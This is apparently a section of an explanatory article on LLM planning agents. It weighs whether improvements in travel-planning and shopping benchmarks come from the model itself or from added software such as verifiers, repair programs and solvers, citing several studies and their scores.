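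### Does the ability come from the model or the software?

Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that when a person keeps prompting a model until it gives the right answer, the credit belongs to the person, who knew which answers were wrong. When a program guides the model instead, whether the program or the model deserves the credit differs between these systems.

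In Hao and colleagues' system, GPT-4 could turn a request into constraints but could rarely find a valid trip itself, and Z3 did the search. SBCO's shopping gains also came mostly from software. To check whether a cart has the right product, its verifiers often have to identify that product, and the repair program then adds it. When the researchers attached the same verifiers and repair program to a much weaker Mistral model, the model's partial score rose from 62.3 to 94.4, almost equal to GPT-5.4-mini's 94.6.

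In travel planning, by contrast, the repair depends mainly on the model rewriting its plan, and the same transfer raised Mistral's partial score only from 32.2 to 42.1. When HGM-Dual evolved a harness for Mistral from scratch, the partial score rose similarly, from 32 to 42, but fully correct trips stayed at 1.6%. Better software evidently depends on a model that can already do much of the planning.

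GPT-5.4-mini seems to be such a model. Its weights didn't change, and some of the additions were only reminders and checklists, so part of the gain must come from using its existing abilities better. But other additions did some of the work for it, such as sorting the trains. Paul and colleagues didn't separate these two effects, which would require testing a version with the new instructions but none of the new tools.

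A model may also produce a right answer without being able to recognise it. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of a set of command-line tasks in one attempt, and at least one of five attempts succeeded on 92.1%. When another language model chose among the five, the score was 86.5%. On 5.6% of the tasks, the second model chose a failed attempt even though at least one of the others had succeeded.

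Whether an improvement comes from the model or from the software around it matters most when an agent moves to a new kind of plan. A stronger model may be better at planning both holidays and conferences, but a tool that sorts trains or a verifier that checks hotel ratings won't help it assign speakers to rooms, so developers would have to build new tools and verifiers.
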